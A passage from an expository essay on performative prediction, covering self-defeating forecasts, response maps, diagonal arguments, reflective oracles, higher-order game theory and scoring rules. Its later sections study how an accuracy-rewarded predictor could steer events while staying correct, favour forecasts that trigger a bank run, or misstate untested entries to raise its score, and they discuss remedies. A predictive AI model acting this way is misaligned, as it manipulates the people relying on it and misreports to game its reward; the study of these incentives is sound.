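Allen (1981), in *Generic Existence of Completely Revealing Equilibria for Economies with Uncertainty*, proved a related result for economies in which traders' characteristics, such as their preferences, do not vary too much between states. Allen and Jordan explain that such results also need assumptions about dimensions, roughly that there are enough prices to carry the information. If two signals can each vary continuously, a single price that responds continuously to both can't distinguish every combination of them.

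Radner's argument also assumes that traders can detect arbitrarily small differences in price. If the exchange rounds prices to the nearest 0.01, and the owner can tell the state and holds between 3.99 and 4.01 shares in the strong state, both states show a price of 3.00. No correct table exists for any holding in that range, so rounding turns an isolated exception into a small range of exceptions.

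Restrictions on trading can make the failure more robust. In *Constraints and Non-Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibria*, Marín and Olivier consider a trader, Mr A, who has private information about an asset but owns none of it. He would like to sell it short (sell borrowed shares) if his signal is below some cutoff, but the rules forbid this. He therefore stays out of the market whenever his signal is below the cutoff, and the price should reveal only that it is.

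But another trader, Mr B, sometimes suffers a shock that makes the asset less useful to him and lowers its price. If the price doesn't reveal Mr A's exact signal, Mr A may want to buy at this low price when his signal is just below the cutoff. Once he trades, the price must reveal his signal, which contradicts the assumption. Marín and Olivier show that small changes to the economy, or new assets, do not remove the problem.

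This result relies on Marín and Olivier's stricter definition of equilibrium, under which prices can reveal only information that affects somebody's trades. Under the usual definition, a price could reveal what Mr A knows even when he stays out of the market, which they consider economically unreasonable. A forecasting service doesn't face this restriction, because it can publish information without trading on it. Their example therefore shows that nonexistence can be robust in markets, but it does not apply directly to published maps.

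Radner's result doesn't make a correct bridge map possible either. Kreps's example fails only because two prices happen to be equal, and a small change separates them, but the bridge failures persist after small changes. There is still no correct map when the threshold assistant's threshold moves to 0.47, or when the habitual risk for the drivers who judge the whole map changes from 0.6 to 0.61.

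### Public predictions based on market data

Jordan studied public predictions in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, in which people trade before they know everything that affects the value of what they trade. Jordan found that a correct prediction may require a very narrow class of data, which suggests that a forecaster can lose accuracy by using more information.

Suppose a public forecaster in Kreps's market predicts the share's payoff from its price, and the owner believes the prediction. No such prediction can be correct. If the prices in the two states differ, a correct forecaster must predict an average payoff of 4 at one price and 5 at the other. The owner then knows the state, and the prices become equal. If the prices are equal, the forecaster can only report that the two states are equally likely, and the prices then differ.

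If the forecaster ignores the price and always reports that the average payoff is equally likely to be 4 or 5, the prediction is correct, because trading doesn't affect the payoff. But this prediction is less useful, since it never helps the owner tell one day from another.

### A device that defies predictions

Philosophers have discussed an even simpler obstacle to prediction since the 1960s. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box, which would be easy to build, flashes red when it is fed the prediction "green" and green when it is fed the prediction "red".

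In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time. In a deterministic universe, these fix everything that happens later, so the intelligence could calculate the whole future. But if it had to feed its prediction into the box, the prediction would be wrong, a problem known as the *paradox of predictability*.

One response is that no predictor inside the universe could know enough. Ismael points out that, according to relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so an event even slightly in the future can depend on influences that have not yet reached the predictor. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst defends an explanation that Ismael proposed and later abandoned. On this view, laws of nature are only patterns in the whole history of the universe, including its future, so a predictor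 that is going to meet the box cannot yet know the laws.

These arguments don't explain why this prediction fails, though they may show that no physical system could predict everything. Knowing how the box is wired is enough to say exactly what it will do with either input. Dorst similarly objects to explanations that depend on imprecise measurements, because an engineer could build a device that tolerates small errors, so a predictor with imperfect measurements could still work out its behaviour.

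Ismael's other explanation is more convincing. The box is easy to predict when someone else supplies the input, but when the predictor supplies it, every calculation of what the box will do has to include the predictor's own answer. More information or a faster computer doesn't help, because the box always acts after receiving that answer. Its response function, R(red) = green and R(green) = red, has no fixed point.

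Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, reaches a similar conclusion using a device with two buttons. A predictor reports "red" by pressing the red button, but that button lights the green bulb, so reporting the prediction makes it false. Syrakos concludes that the paradox shows only that nobody can predict an event while acting to disprove the prediction, and that it has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable.

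### Showing the device a conditional prediction

The predictor could instead show Ismael's box a response map, which is a conditional prediction: if the box receives "red", it will flash green, and if it receives "green", it will flash red. The map remains true after the box receives it, because the box reacts only to the words "red" and "green" as predictions of its next flash. The map would be false only if the box flashed the colour it had received, which would make an ordinary prediction come true.

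An engineer could build another box that does read the map. It stores the two entries, and when it is fed a colour, it looks up the entry for that colour and flashes the opposite. No map is correct for this box, for the same reason that none of the four maps was correct for the bridge. If the predictor gives it the map that was true of Ismael's box and then feeds it "red", it looks up the entry "green" and flashes red, so the simple prediction comes true but the map is false.

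The same thing happens on the bridge with map C. Whether the service announces "jam" or "clear", the announcement comes true, although both entries in the map are false. A service that cared only about the accuracy of its announcements could therefore have a perfect record with a false map, but an honest service could not publish entries it knew were wrong.

### What a predictor can know and what it can tell

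A predictor can know how the map-reading box works and calculate what the box will do after any map and any colour. If the predictor shows the box a map with "red" on both lines, the box will flash green whatever colour it then receives. The predictor can record this result privately or tell someone who will keep it from the box. But if the predictor changes the map to list green, the box will flash red.

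A predictor that cannot give a correct answer may still be able to work out what will happen. Suppose a computer must feed a prediction into Ismael's box and is programmed to print "red" if it finds no correct answer. The computer can work out that it will print "red" and that the box will then flash green. Printing "green" instead would also be wrong, because the box would then flash red.

Dorst credits Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers with stressing that the paradox arises only because the prediction is itself a physical event. An observer who keeps a prediction private can work out what the computer will print and what the box will do, then write down the box's action. The observer's note is separate from both, so it can match whatever the box does. But the laws of nature already fix both the computer's printout and the box's action, and nothing guarantees that these two will match.

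A published map is limited in the same way as the computer's printout. The service can privately keep T(M), a complete and correct list of what will happen after it publishes M. It can publish that list truthfully only if the list equals M, which is not true for any of the four maps.

The service could add a true footnote to a false map, but the footnote may become false if the drivers' assistant uses it. Suppose the service publishes map A, which lists "jam" on both lines, with a footnote saying that the opposite of every entry will happen. If the assistant reads only the entries, the footnote is correct, and a few drivers who read it themselves can cross an empty bridge. If the assistant also takes the footnote into account, it will expect a clear bridge and send everyone across. The bridge will then jam, making the entries right and the footnote wrong.

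## Whether the regress of maps about maps ends

The footnote to map A became false when the drivers' assistant took it into account. The service could add a note about the footnote, but the assistant could read that too, and the service would then need another note.

This regress could end in several ways. The service can stop if the table it has published is correct. A single report might also list the effects of its own publication, so no further report is needed. Or further tables might stop affecting the traffic, even though someone could always write another one.

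### Two forecasts, four maps, sixteen maps about maps

Suppose again that the service can announce only "jam" or "clear" and that the bridge either jams or stays clear. The two possible forecasts are level 0. A response map is level 1 and lists one of the two outcomes for each forecast, so there are four possible maps, A to D. A level-2 map lists an outcome for each level-1 map the service might publish, and a level-3 map does the same for level-2 maps.

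| Level | Lists an outcome for each | How many exist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (a single forecast) | 2 |
| 1 | forecast | 2² = 4 |
| 2 | level-1 map | 2⁴ = 16 |
| 3 | level-2 map | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 |

If one level has n members, the next has 2ⁿ, which is always larger. Level 4 has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ members, a number with 19,729 digits.

For the assistant that reversed every entry, one level-2 map lists what follows each of the maps A to D if the service then announces "jam", and another lists what follows if it announces "clear". Each list has four entries and can be filled in 16 ways, so a table combining both lists has eight entries, and there are 16 × 16 = 256 such tables.

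### When the service can stop

A self-consistent map doesn't need a level-2 map to correct it. When 30% of drivers on the smooth bridge look up the entry, the correct map gives 0.635 for a forecast of 0.2, and that figure already includes the effect of their reading it. Someone could still work out what would have happened if the service had published each of the other possible maps, but a commuter deciding whether to drive tonight doesn't need to know that.

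If a map turns out to be wrong, the service can publish another map of the same size and doesn't need a larger table, as when republishing converged on a correct map for the step-shaped bridge. Maitzen's regress likewise continues only because each reply adds a new statement about the last one.

If no map is correct, a larger table helps only when readers don't use it. The eight-entry table correctly describes the assistant as long as the assistant reads only maps. Suppose its developers update it to look up the published map and the announcement in that table, and then bring about the opposite of what it finds. All eight entries would then be false in each of the 256 possible tables. A level-3 table would fail in the same way if the assistant read it.

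Many human readers would stop early, since most players of the guessing game reason only a step or two ahead. Suppose 30% of drivers use the map, 30% of those also use a level-2 table, and so on. Then 9% use level 2, 2.7% use level 3, and 0.8% use level 4. If each driver has a proportional effect on the risk, levels 4 and above together change it by less than one percentage point, and a service that can tolerate that error can ignore them. It could not ignore them if most drivers relied on an assistant that read every available table.

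### Cantor's diagonal argument

With numbered levels, each table covers only the level below, so no table can list what follows its own publication. The service could drop the numbering and let every report list an outcome for each of the service's reports, including itself. Suppose the service has three reports, X, Y and Z. The assistant looks up the outcome that the published report lists for itself and brings about the opposite.

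| | If the service publishes X | If it publishes Y | If it publishes Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in X | jam | clear | jam |
| Listed in Y | clear | clear | jam |
| Listed in Z | jam | jam | clear |
| What happens | clear | jam | jam |

The bottom row differs from X in the first column, from Y in the second and from Z in the third, so it matches no row above it. The service could add a fourth report, W, that copies the bottom row. But W also needs an entry for its own publication, and the assistant will make that entry false. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) explains that a larger table does not help, because each new row fails at its own entry on the diagonal.

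The mathematician Georg Cantor used this argument in 1891 to compare the sizes of infinite sets. Write E(a, x) for the outcome that report a lists for the publication of report x. A *reaction* is any function h that gives an outcome, jam or clear, for every report. Define one reaction by

h(x) = the opposite of E(x, x).

Suppose some report a described this reaction correctly. Then E(a, x) = h(x) for every x, and taking x = a gives E(a, a) = h(a). But h(a) is the opposite of E(a, a), which is a contradiction. So no stock of reports can describe every possible reaction to the reports in it.

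A stock of three reports cannot describe every possible reaction, because with two outcomes there are eight. The diagonal argument extends this result to infinite stocks. Adding outcomes does not help. Higuchi proves that if every function counts as a possible reaction, a stock can describe them all only when there is one possible outcome.

The missing reaction is that of a contrarian audience, which always responds to a report differently from the way the report lists for itself. But the service only needs to describe the reaction its readers actually have, not every possible reaction.

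### Lawvere's fixed-point theorem

Suppose the reports list probabilities, and drivers respond smoothly to the published report's entry for itself. If that entry is m, the bridge jams with probability 0.9 − 0.8m.

| | If the service publishes X | If it publishes Y | If it publishes Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in X | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Listed in Y | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Listed in Z | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
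| What happens | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Report Z is entirely correct, both about what would follow each of the other reports and about what follows its own publication. This is possible because 0.5 solves m = 0.9 − 0.8m. With the threshold assistant, no entry matches the risk it leads to, so no report could be entirely correct.

In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere proved a theorem that covers both tables. Let g be a function that turns a listed outcome into an actual one, such as 0.9 − 0.8m. The theorem states that if a stock contains a report for every permitted reaction, then every permitted g has a fixed point. To prove it, take the reaction h(x) = g(E(x, x)). Some report a describes it, so

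E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)),

and g leaves the outcome E(a, a) unchanged. Cantor's result follows because reversing jam and clear leaves neither outcome unchanged. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* lists other diagonal arguments that are instances of the theorem, including Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the proof that no program can decide whether every other program will halt.

Higuchi points out that the proof uses only one report for any particular g. On the smooth bridge that report is Z, which is correct even though X, Y and Z together describe very few of the possible reactions.

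Whether Lawvere's theorem rules out a complete stock also depends on which reactions are permitted. If all reactions are permitted, some g has no fixed point, and no stock is complete. But every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, so if readers can react only continuously, the theorem does not rule out a complete stock, though it doesn't show that one exists either.

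### Scott's domains

The lambda calculus, Alonzo Church's notation for functions, lets any function take any function as its input, including itself. A mathematical model of this notation needs a collection D whose members correspond exactly to the functions from D to D. Cantor's argument rules this out if D has more than one member and all functions count. The logician Dana Scott found such a collection in 1969 by counting only functions that are continuous in a special sense. According to Ericson (2026), in *A Lean 4 Formalization of Scott's Continuous Lattices (1972)*, he discovered it while trying to explain why it was impossible.

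Scott allowed only functions whose input is information that can grow. Learning more about the input can add to the output but never remove any of it, and each piece of output depends on a limited amount of input. He then built D in levels, like the levels of maps. D₀ is a simple starting collection, D₁ contains the permitted functions from D₀ to itself, D₂ contains those from D₁ to itself, and so on. A member of the limit, D∞, has one component at every level, and each component approximates the next. Scott proved that D∞ matches the collection of permitted functions from D∞ to itself, so adding another level produces nothing new. Ericson has checked this proof and the other numbered results in Scott's paper by computer.

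Higuchi gives an example with sets of whole numbers, in which each number is the code for an instruction. The number 14 means "output 4" and 98 means "output 7 if the input contains both 1 and 2", so the set {14, 98} is a short program. It produces {4, 7} when its input is {1, 2}, but only {4} when its input is itself, because {14, 98} contains neither 1 nor 2. Every permitted function from sets to sets has such a program, although the program may be infinite.

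For the bridge, however, this solution excludes the readers who cause the difficulty. Suppose an entry can be "jam", "clear" or blank, where a blank carries less information than the other two. The solution permits a program that swaps "jam" and "clear" and returns a blank for a blank. The program's only fixed point is the blank, so a correct report would contain no forecast.

But the bridge will either jam or stay clear even if the entry is blank. Suppose drivers who find a blank cross out of habit and the bridge jams. Under Scott's rule, filling in the blank could not change that outcome, but the assistant changes it when the entry is "jam", so the rule does not permit the assistant's reaction. Scott's construction ends the regress for programs, which may run forever without producing an answer, but traffic always has an outcome.

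### Universal programs and reflective oracles

The theory of computation has a similar escape, because a program may run forever. If a program took two numbers, always halted with an answer of 0 or 1, and included among its rows every program that does the same for one number, reversing its diagonal would give a program missing from those rows. A universal program, which can run any other program, avoids this contradiction because a program written to reverse its own answer never finishes. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (SamEisenstat, 2017) quotes Kurt Gödel's remark that this happens "by a kind of miracle".

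Programs can also refer to themselves without a regress. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, for any computable rule that rewrites programs, some program behaves exactly as its rewritten version does. A program can therefore print its own text without containing a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on.

SamEisenstat describes a system in which every report gives a definite probability. A *reflective oracle* is an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the oracle. One such question is whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above one half. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly one half, in which case it may answer at random.

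A program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would return yes, and the program would always output 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would return no, and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half, and the oracle must return yes half the time.

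SamEisenstat proved that, with a reflective oracle, one program can list the behaviour of every program that is certain to output 0 or 1, including those that consult the oracle. This gives a complete set of reports for reactions of this kind, with no blank entries. Known proofs that reflective oracles exist use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also gives stable models in performative prediction. With such an oracle, though, readers cannot test whether a probability has exactly reached a threshold. On the bridge, the threshold assistant would have to accept a random answer when the listed risk was exactly 0.5.

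### Garrabrant's question

In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), Scott Garrabrant asked whether ordinary continuity would be enough. The problem is to find a space X and a continuous function from X onto the collection of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. Garrabrant thought of the members of X as agents that can observe one another. Each agent has a policy, which gives its probability of taking some action when it meets any given agent. The question is whether X can contain an agent for every continuous policy.

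The members of X could also be reports. Each report would list a risk for every report in X, and a small change to a report would change its list only slightly. The question is then whether every continuous reaction could have a report that describes it.

Some variants are impossible. If the outcomes lie on a circle instead of an interval, rotating the circle by half a turn moves every point, so Lawvere's theorem rules out a complete stock. Reports and reactions also cannot match one to one, continuously in both directions. Eisenstat showed that such a match would give a continuous rule for choosing a fixed point of every continuous function on [0, 1], and no such rule exists.

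An example shows why no such rule exists. Let R(p) = p + t, cut off at 0 and 1. The only fixed point is 0 when t is slightly below zero and 1 when t is slightly above it. Any rule must therefore jump from 0 to 1 as t crosses zero, even though the function hardly changes.

In the discussion below Garrabrant's post, David Simmons ruled out locally compact Polish spaces, a large class that includes the real line. This also answers a question posed on the blog Mathematics and Computation in 2007, whether the real line could work. Simmons also proved that no space with a measure of distance works if "continuous" means *uniformly* continuous. A reaction is uniformly continuous if, for any given accuracy in the response, the same precision of reading is enough for every report. Given any proposed stock, Simmons constructs a reaction that requires more precise reading than the stock's own lists do.

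A finite example shows how fast the required precision grows. Suppose reports are strings of binary digits and drivers react only to the first ten. Those ten digits can take 1,024 forms, so there are 2 to the power 1,024 possible yes-or-no reactions. For a stock to hold a different report for each reaction, its reports need at least 1,024 digits. Drivers must then read 1,024 digits instead of ten to know which reaction a report describes. To describe every possible reaction to those longer reports, each report would need 2 to the power 1,024 digits. Putting all the reports in one stock therefore doesn't remove the levels, because each level still requires longer reports than the one before.

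*Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020) offers a proof that no space has the property Garrabrant asked for. The proof would settle the question, but it appears to have a gap. It relies on a restricted model of mathematics that contains everything a program could compute from the model's contents, and it requires a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, inside the model, that has no fixed point there.

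In one dimension there is no such function. If some fraction is a fixed point, the model contains it. If not, a program can check whether the function lies above or below the diagonal at the midpoint of the interval, keep the half where it must cross, and repeat. This converges to a fixed point that the model must also contain. Functions without computable fixed points exist on a square, so the argument would need at least two dimensions. Higuchi's survey, revised in October 2026, describes the scope of McCallum's work without reproducing the proofs. The question remains open outside the cases that Simmons excluded.

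Two results are positive, but they change the question. McCallum also argues that a stock of reports exists if reports can be close in two senses, one stricter than the other. Readers must react similarly to reports that are close in the looser sense, but the lists in two reports need to be similar only if the reports are close in the stricter sense. The stock is at least as large as the set of real numbers, and McCallum doubts that anything so big has practical uses. *The Countable Reals* (2024) describes an alternative mathematical universe in which the whole numbers can list every sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. Numbered reports could then describe every reaction to numbered reports. In ordinary mathematics, Cantor's argument shows that no such list exists.

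Even if a suitable space existed, it would cover only readers who react continuously. One commenter pointed out that the agents in Garrabrant's post could not play Matching Pennies perfectly, because the best reply switches abruptly when the opponent's chance of playing heads passes one half. The threshold assistant also switches abruptly, so a space of all continuous reactions would not include it.

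### Players who respond to responses

Game theorists have built hierarchies like this to study players who can predict one another. *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, by Diffractor, describes one. A level-0 player simply acts. A level-1 player responds to the opponent's action. A level-2 player examines the opponent's level-1 rule and chooses an action to exploit it. A level-3 player examines a level-2 rule and chooses a level-1 rule.

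In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A level-1 driver does the opposite of what the other driver does. A level-2 driver who knows this will commit to going straight.

The hierarchy gives a definite result when one of two players is exactly one level higher. If a level-3 player meets a level-2 player, the level-3 player reads the other's rule and picks a level-1 rule. The level-2 player reads that level-1 rule and picks an action, and the rule then determines the level-3 player's reply. But if both players are at level 2, each needs to read a level-1 rule that the other does not have. Diffractor considers giving each player rules for two successive levels, but the result may then depend on whose rule is applied first. If each player tries to go one level above the other, they will never settle on a level.

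The bridge service has the same advantage if it knows how drivers react to maps and chooses its map accordingly. It loses this advantage if the drivers' assistants predict its choice and adjust their reactions beforehand. The service then needs to know the assistants' final rule to choose a map, and the assistants need to know the service's choice to settle on a rule.

Diffractor also describes Vanessa Kosoy's *metathreat hierarchy*, which allows players at the same level. Both players choose strategies at random, and each responds to the other's latest choice one level down. Under suitable conditions, this process converges to a stable probability distribution. The players draw their lower-level strategies from that distribution and repeat the process until they reach actions. Diffractor notes that little else is known about it.

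*My take on higher-order game theory*, by Nisan, also uses fixed points to handle agents of the same order. An agent of order n + 1 has beliefs about its opponent as an agent of order n and uses them to choose its own successor of order n. When two agents of the same order meet, they find a pair of beliefs that are correct given how both of them respond. They then draw their successors, which play each other in the same way until only actions remain. First-order agents that respond optimally to their beliefs reach a Nash equilibrium.

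Nisan suggests that Scott's construction could extend this to an infinite order. An infinite-order agent would have beliefs about infinite-order agents and choose an infinite-order successor. "Fortunately the hierarchy ends at infinity", Nisan writes, but the construction is unfinished. Nisan has not settled how to define probabilities on these spaces, or whether the spaces must contain sets of probabilities to allow for several fixed points. It is also unclear whether higher-order agents could continuously calculate the fixed points they need. This is a serious difficulty because a fixed point can jump, as that of the function p + t does when t passes zero.

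Continuity would also stop the hierarchy at infinity. A commenter asked whether one could build further levels above the infinite one, and Nisan replied that the next level would fit inside it. Without continuity, the levels would never end, and agents of the same order might have no equilibrium.

### Howard's metagames

Some questions need only a few levels of maps. Nigel Howard's *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971) analyses games by adding players' policies for responding to one another. Its best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

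Ann has two actions. If Bob can respond to her action, he has four policies, and if Ann can respond to Bob's policy, she has sixteen. These are the same numbers as for forecasts, maps and maps about maps. Suppose Bob's policy is to copy Ann's action, and Ann's policy is to cooperate if Bob has that policy and defect otherwise. Then both cooperate, and neither can do better by changing policy. If Ann defected, Bob would too, and if Bob chose any other policy, Ann would defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium at this level, although it is not one in the original game.

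Howard proved that adding one level for each player is enough to find every outcome that is stable at some level, so two players need two levels. Further levels add enormous numbers of policies but no new stable outcomes.

This result does not establish which stable outcome will occur. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, mutual defection also remains stable. The result also gives the service no stopping point, because the service needs to know the actual risk after its report, and another layer of reactions can change that risk even if the stable outcomes stay the same.

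### Beliefs and knowledge about others' beliefs

Drivers' decisions also depend on what they think other drivers expect. A full description of one driver would include beliefs about the traffic, about other drivers' beliefs about the traffic, about their beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. Game theorists summarise this sequence as the driver's *type*, which gives the driver's beliefs about both the traffic and the other drivers' types.

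Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that if beliefs are probabilities and certain technical conditions hold, types can cover every possible sequence. Once all the finite levels are fixed and agree with one another, they determine what the driver believes about other drivers' entire sequences, so no further level is needed.

For knowledge, by contrast, Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet showed in 1998 that no level of the hierarchy is high enough to settle what people know about one another's knowledge. For any level, even an infinite one, some situations are identical up to that level but differ above it.

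For every number n, a driver may think it possible that more than n cars will come, and still rule out an infinite number. So knowing what the driver considers possible for each n is not enough to tell whether the driver has ruled out infinitely many cars. We can tell from the probabilities the driver gives to more than n cars, because the probability of infinitely many cars is the limit of those probabilities as n grows.

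Whether a complete collection of beliefs exists also depends on the language used to express them. In *The Power of Paradox*, Brandenburger (2001) describes an impossible belief that he and Jerome Keisler found. Ann believes that Bob believes that she thinks his belief about her is false. If she does think it false, the belief she attributes to Bob is true, so she should not think it false. If she doesn't, the belief she attributes to him is false, so she should think it false. No system can contain every belief expressible in a sufficiently rich language, because it would have to contain this impossible one. Higuchi notes that Samson Abramsky and Jonathan Zvesper later derived the paradox from a version of Lawvere's theorem.

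A less expressive language can have a complete system of beliefs, but those beliefs may be false. In one of Brandenburger's examples, Ann is certain that Bob will continue a game, but Bob ends it. The service could also describe drivers' mistaken expectations at every level without a regress. Publishing that description might change the drivers' expectations, and the description would then stay correct only if it had already accounted for the change.

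## Several correct maps: the choice among them, and reporting a set

The threshold assistant left the service with no correct map. Readers who go along with what they read cause the opposite problem, since they can make many maps correct. Suppose a regulator publishes a response map for a bank, with an entry for each of eleven forecasts of failure, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Depositors look up the entry for the forecast they hear. If it is 0.5 or more, so many of them withdraw their money that the bank fails with probability 0.9. Otherwise most leave their money in, and it fails with probability 0.1:

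S(M, p) = 0.9 if M(p) is at least 0.5, and S(M, p) = 0.1 otherwise.

An entry of either 0.1 or 0.9 is correct. The regulator can use either value for each of the 11 forecasts, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 self-consistent maps. If depositors instead responded to an entry as they respond to a forecast in the bank run with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, each entry would have three correct values, and there would be 3¹¹ = 177,147 maps.

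### A choice that accuracy does not settle

If the regulator announces 0.3, the bank fails with probability 0.1 under half of the 2,048 maps and with probability 0.9 under the other half. Whoever picks the map therefore decides how likely the bank is to fail, and any of the maps would be correct. The choice also determines whether later announcements can change that likelihood. If every entry is 0.1, no announcement can start a run. If the entry for 0.2 is 0.1 and the entry for 0.3 is 0.9, the regulator can still make failure unlikely by announcing 0.2 or likely by announcing 0.3.

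A predictor that makes such choices repeatedly can steer events while always being right. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the released forecast of an upward move is between 1/4 and 3/4, the number moves up with that probability, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. Suppose a predictor forecasts 3/4 whenever the number is below 100 and 1/4 whenever it is above. Starting from zero, the number will reach 100 in about 200 steps and then stay close to it.

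The predictor has more correct maps to choose from when some entries are never tested. If the regulator only ever announces 0.3, there are 1,024 correct maps with the same entry for 0.3, and the bank's record fits all of them equally well. These maps may still have different effects. If investors sell the bank's shares when most entries are 0.9, the predictor can move the share price by choosing the ten unused entries. The map remains correct because its entries don't predict the share price.

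An untested entry can also be false. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a decision maker asks a predictor how likely a good outcome is under each of two actions, then takes the one with the higher reported probability. The true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If the predictor is honest, the decision maker takes the first action, and the expected score is −0.69. If it reports 0.2 for the first action and 0.25 for the second, the decision maker takes the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The first action is never taken, so nobody discovers that the report about it was false. The bridge service would run the same risk if its staff asked an oracle for a private map and announced whichever forecast had the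 lowest entry.

### What accuracy rewards favour

For the half-believed bridge, the forecast with the best expected score was not self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is typical. If response functions vary smoothly and at random, then under mild conditions the probability is zero that any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and best-scoring.

The quadratic rule shows why. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty for a forecast p is

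q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures the forecast's error, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. At a self-consistent forecast the error is zero, so a small change in p hardly increases the squared error. But the change also shifts q, which alters the unpredictability at a rate of R′(p)(1 − 2p), where R′(p) is the slope of the response. The predictor can therefore gain by moving away from the self-consistent forecast unless the slope is zero or the forecast is exactly 0.5. The smooth bridge is an exception because its self-consistent forecast is 0.5.

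Oesterheld and colleagues also show that, under the quadratic rule, the error of the best-scoring forecast is at most L times its distance from 0.5, where L is the steepest slope of R. On the half-believed bridge, L is 0.4 and the best-scoring forecast is about 0.61, so the limit is 0.044, which equals the actual error. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear responses, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

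If several forecasts are self-consistent, rewarding accuracy also makes the predictor prefer some of them to others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a strictly proper scoring rule never gives the highest score to a self-consistent forecast that lies between two others. In their bank run example, the quadratic rule gives the following penalties.

| Forecast of a run | Probability of a run | Expected penalty |
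|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 get the same reward, and 0.6 gets much less. A forecast that a run is certain gets the highest reward, even though it is slightly wrong. A predictor that maximized only this reward would make that forecast and so start the run.

A different scoring rule can reduce the error. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct exponential rules that make the error as small as the designer likes, provided the designer knows a bound on the slope of R. But under every rule that achieves a small error, the stakes vary enormously. An expert might stand to gain or lose millions of dollars depending on accuracy near 2/3, but only a few cents near 1/2. With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

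Even the exponential rules score some self-consistent forecasts higher than others. The score rises with the probability of whichever outcome the designer lists first. If the designer lists the run first, the predictor scores higher with a self-consistent forecast of 0.9 than with one of 0.1.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training methods that adjust the forecast towards the latest outcomes without rewarding the predictor for changing those outcomes. When such a method settles, it does so at or near a self-consistent forecast. In the bank run, repeated correction moves a starting forecast of 0.5 down to 0.1 and one of 0.7 up to 0.9. The starting point decides which self-consistent forecast the method reaches, so the predictor isn't choosing one to improve its score, though anyone who controls the starting point can still choose among them.

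### Scoring a whole map

These results concern single forecasts, but they also apply to a map if its readers only look up the entry for the forecast they hear. That entry then acts as the forecast, so scoring the predictor on it creates the same incentives to misstate it and to favor extreme values. The result about three outcomes applies less directly, because a map's entries are not rival outcomes of a single event.

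The incentive to misstate doesn't apply to the regulator's map. Depositors respond to an entry of 0.88 as they do to 0.9, so a small misstatement gains nothing, and the quadratic rule favours correct entries. But the expected penalty is 0.09 whether the entry is 0.1 or 0.9, so all 2,048 maps score equally well, and even a slight inclination of any other kind could determine which one the predictor chooses.

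*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* comes closest to a theory of how to score maps. It distinguishes entries that can come up after the forecaster publishes the map from "counterfactual" entries that cannot. It proves that the usual scoring rules can fail even if readers' reactions don't change the truth of any entry. One of its remedies is to score forecasts by an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the actual probability, without rewarding predictability.

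For a yes-or-no event, two independent trials under the same map and announcement are enough for such an estimate. If y and y′ are the two results, each 0 or 1, and m is the entry, the average value of (m − y)(m − y′) is (m − q)². Used as a penalty, this product averages zero for a correct entry and more than zero for any other. In the bank run, announcing 1 would no longer be advantageous, but 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would tie for the best score, so the predictor would still have no reason to prefer one of them.

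Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. If an action makes the outcome easier to predict, all the scores rise equally and no predictor gains. In the example with two actions, suppose both predictors report 0.2 for the first action, and then one switches to the true figure of 0.5. A decision maker who acts on the more favourable prediction for each action then takes the first action, and the honest predictor scores 0.22 more than the other on average. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this arrangement, the decision maker takes the best action and the predictors report honestly on that action.

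The incentive to be honest about the other actions is weaker. A predictor gains nothing by lying about them, and a rival could exploit a very large lie, but smaller errors can persist. The decision maker could address this by always taking an action on which the predictors disagree, or by sometimes choosing at random. The proof for the disagreement rule assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities.

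Hudson's model also assumes that predictions affect the outcome only through the decision maker's choice of action. This assumption fails when depositors react directly to the map's entries. If two predictors submit the same correct map for the bank, each scores zero, no matter which of the 2,048 correct maps it is.

### A rule outside the predictor

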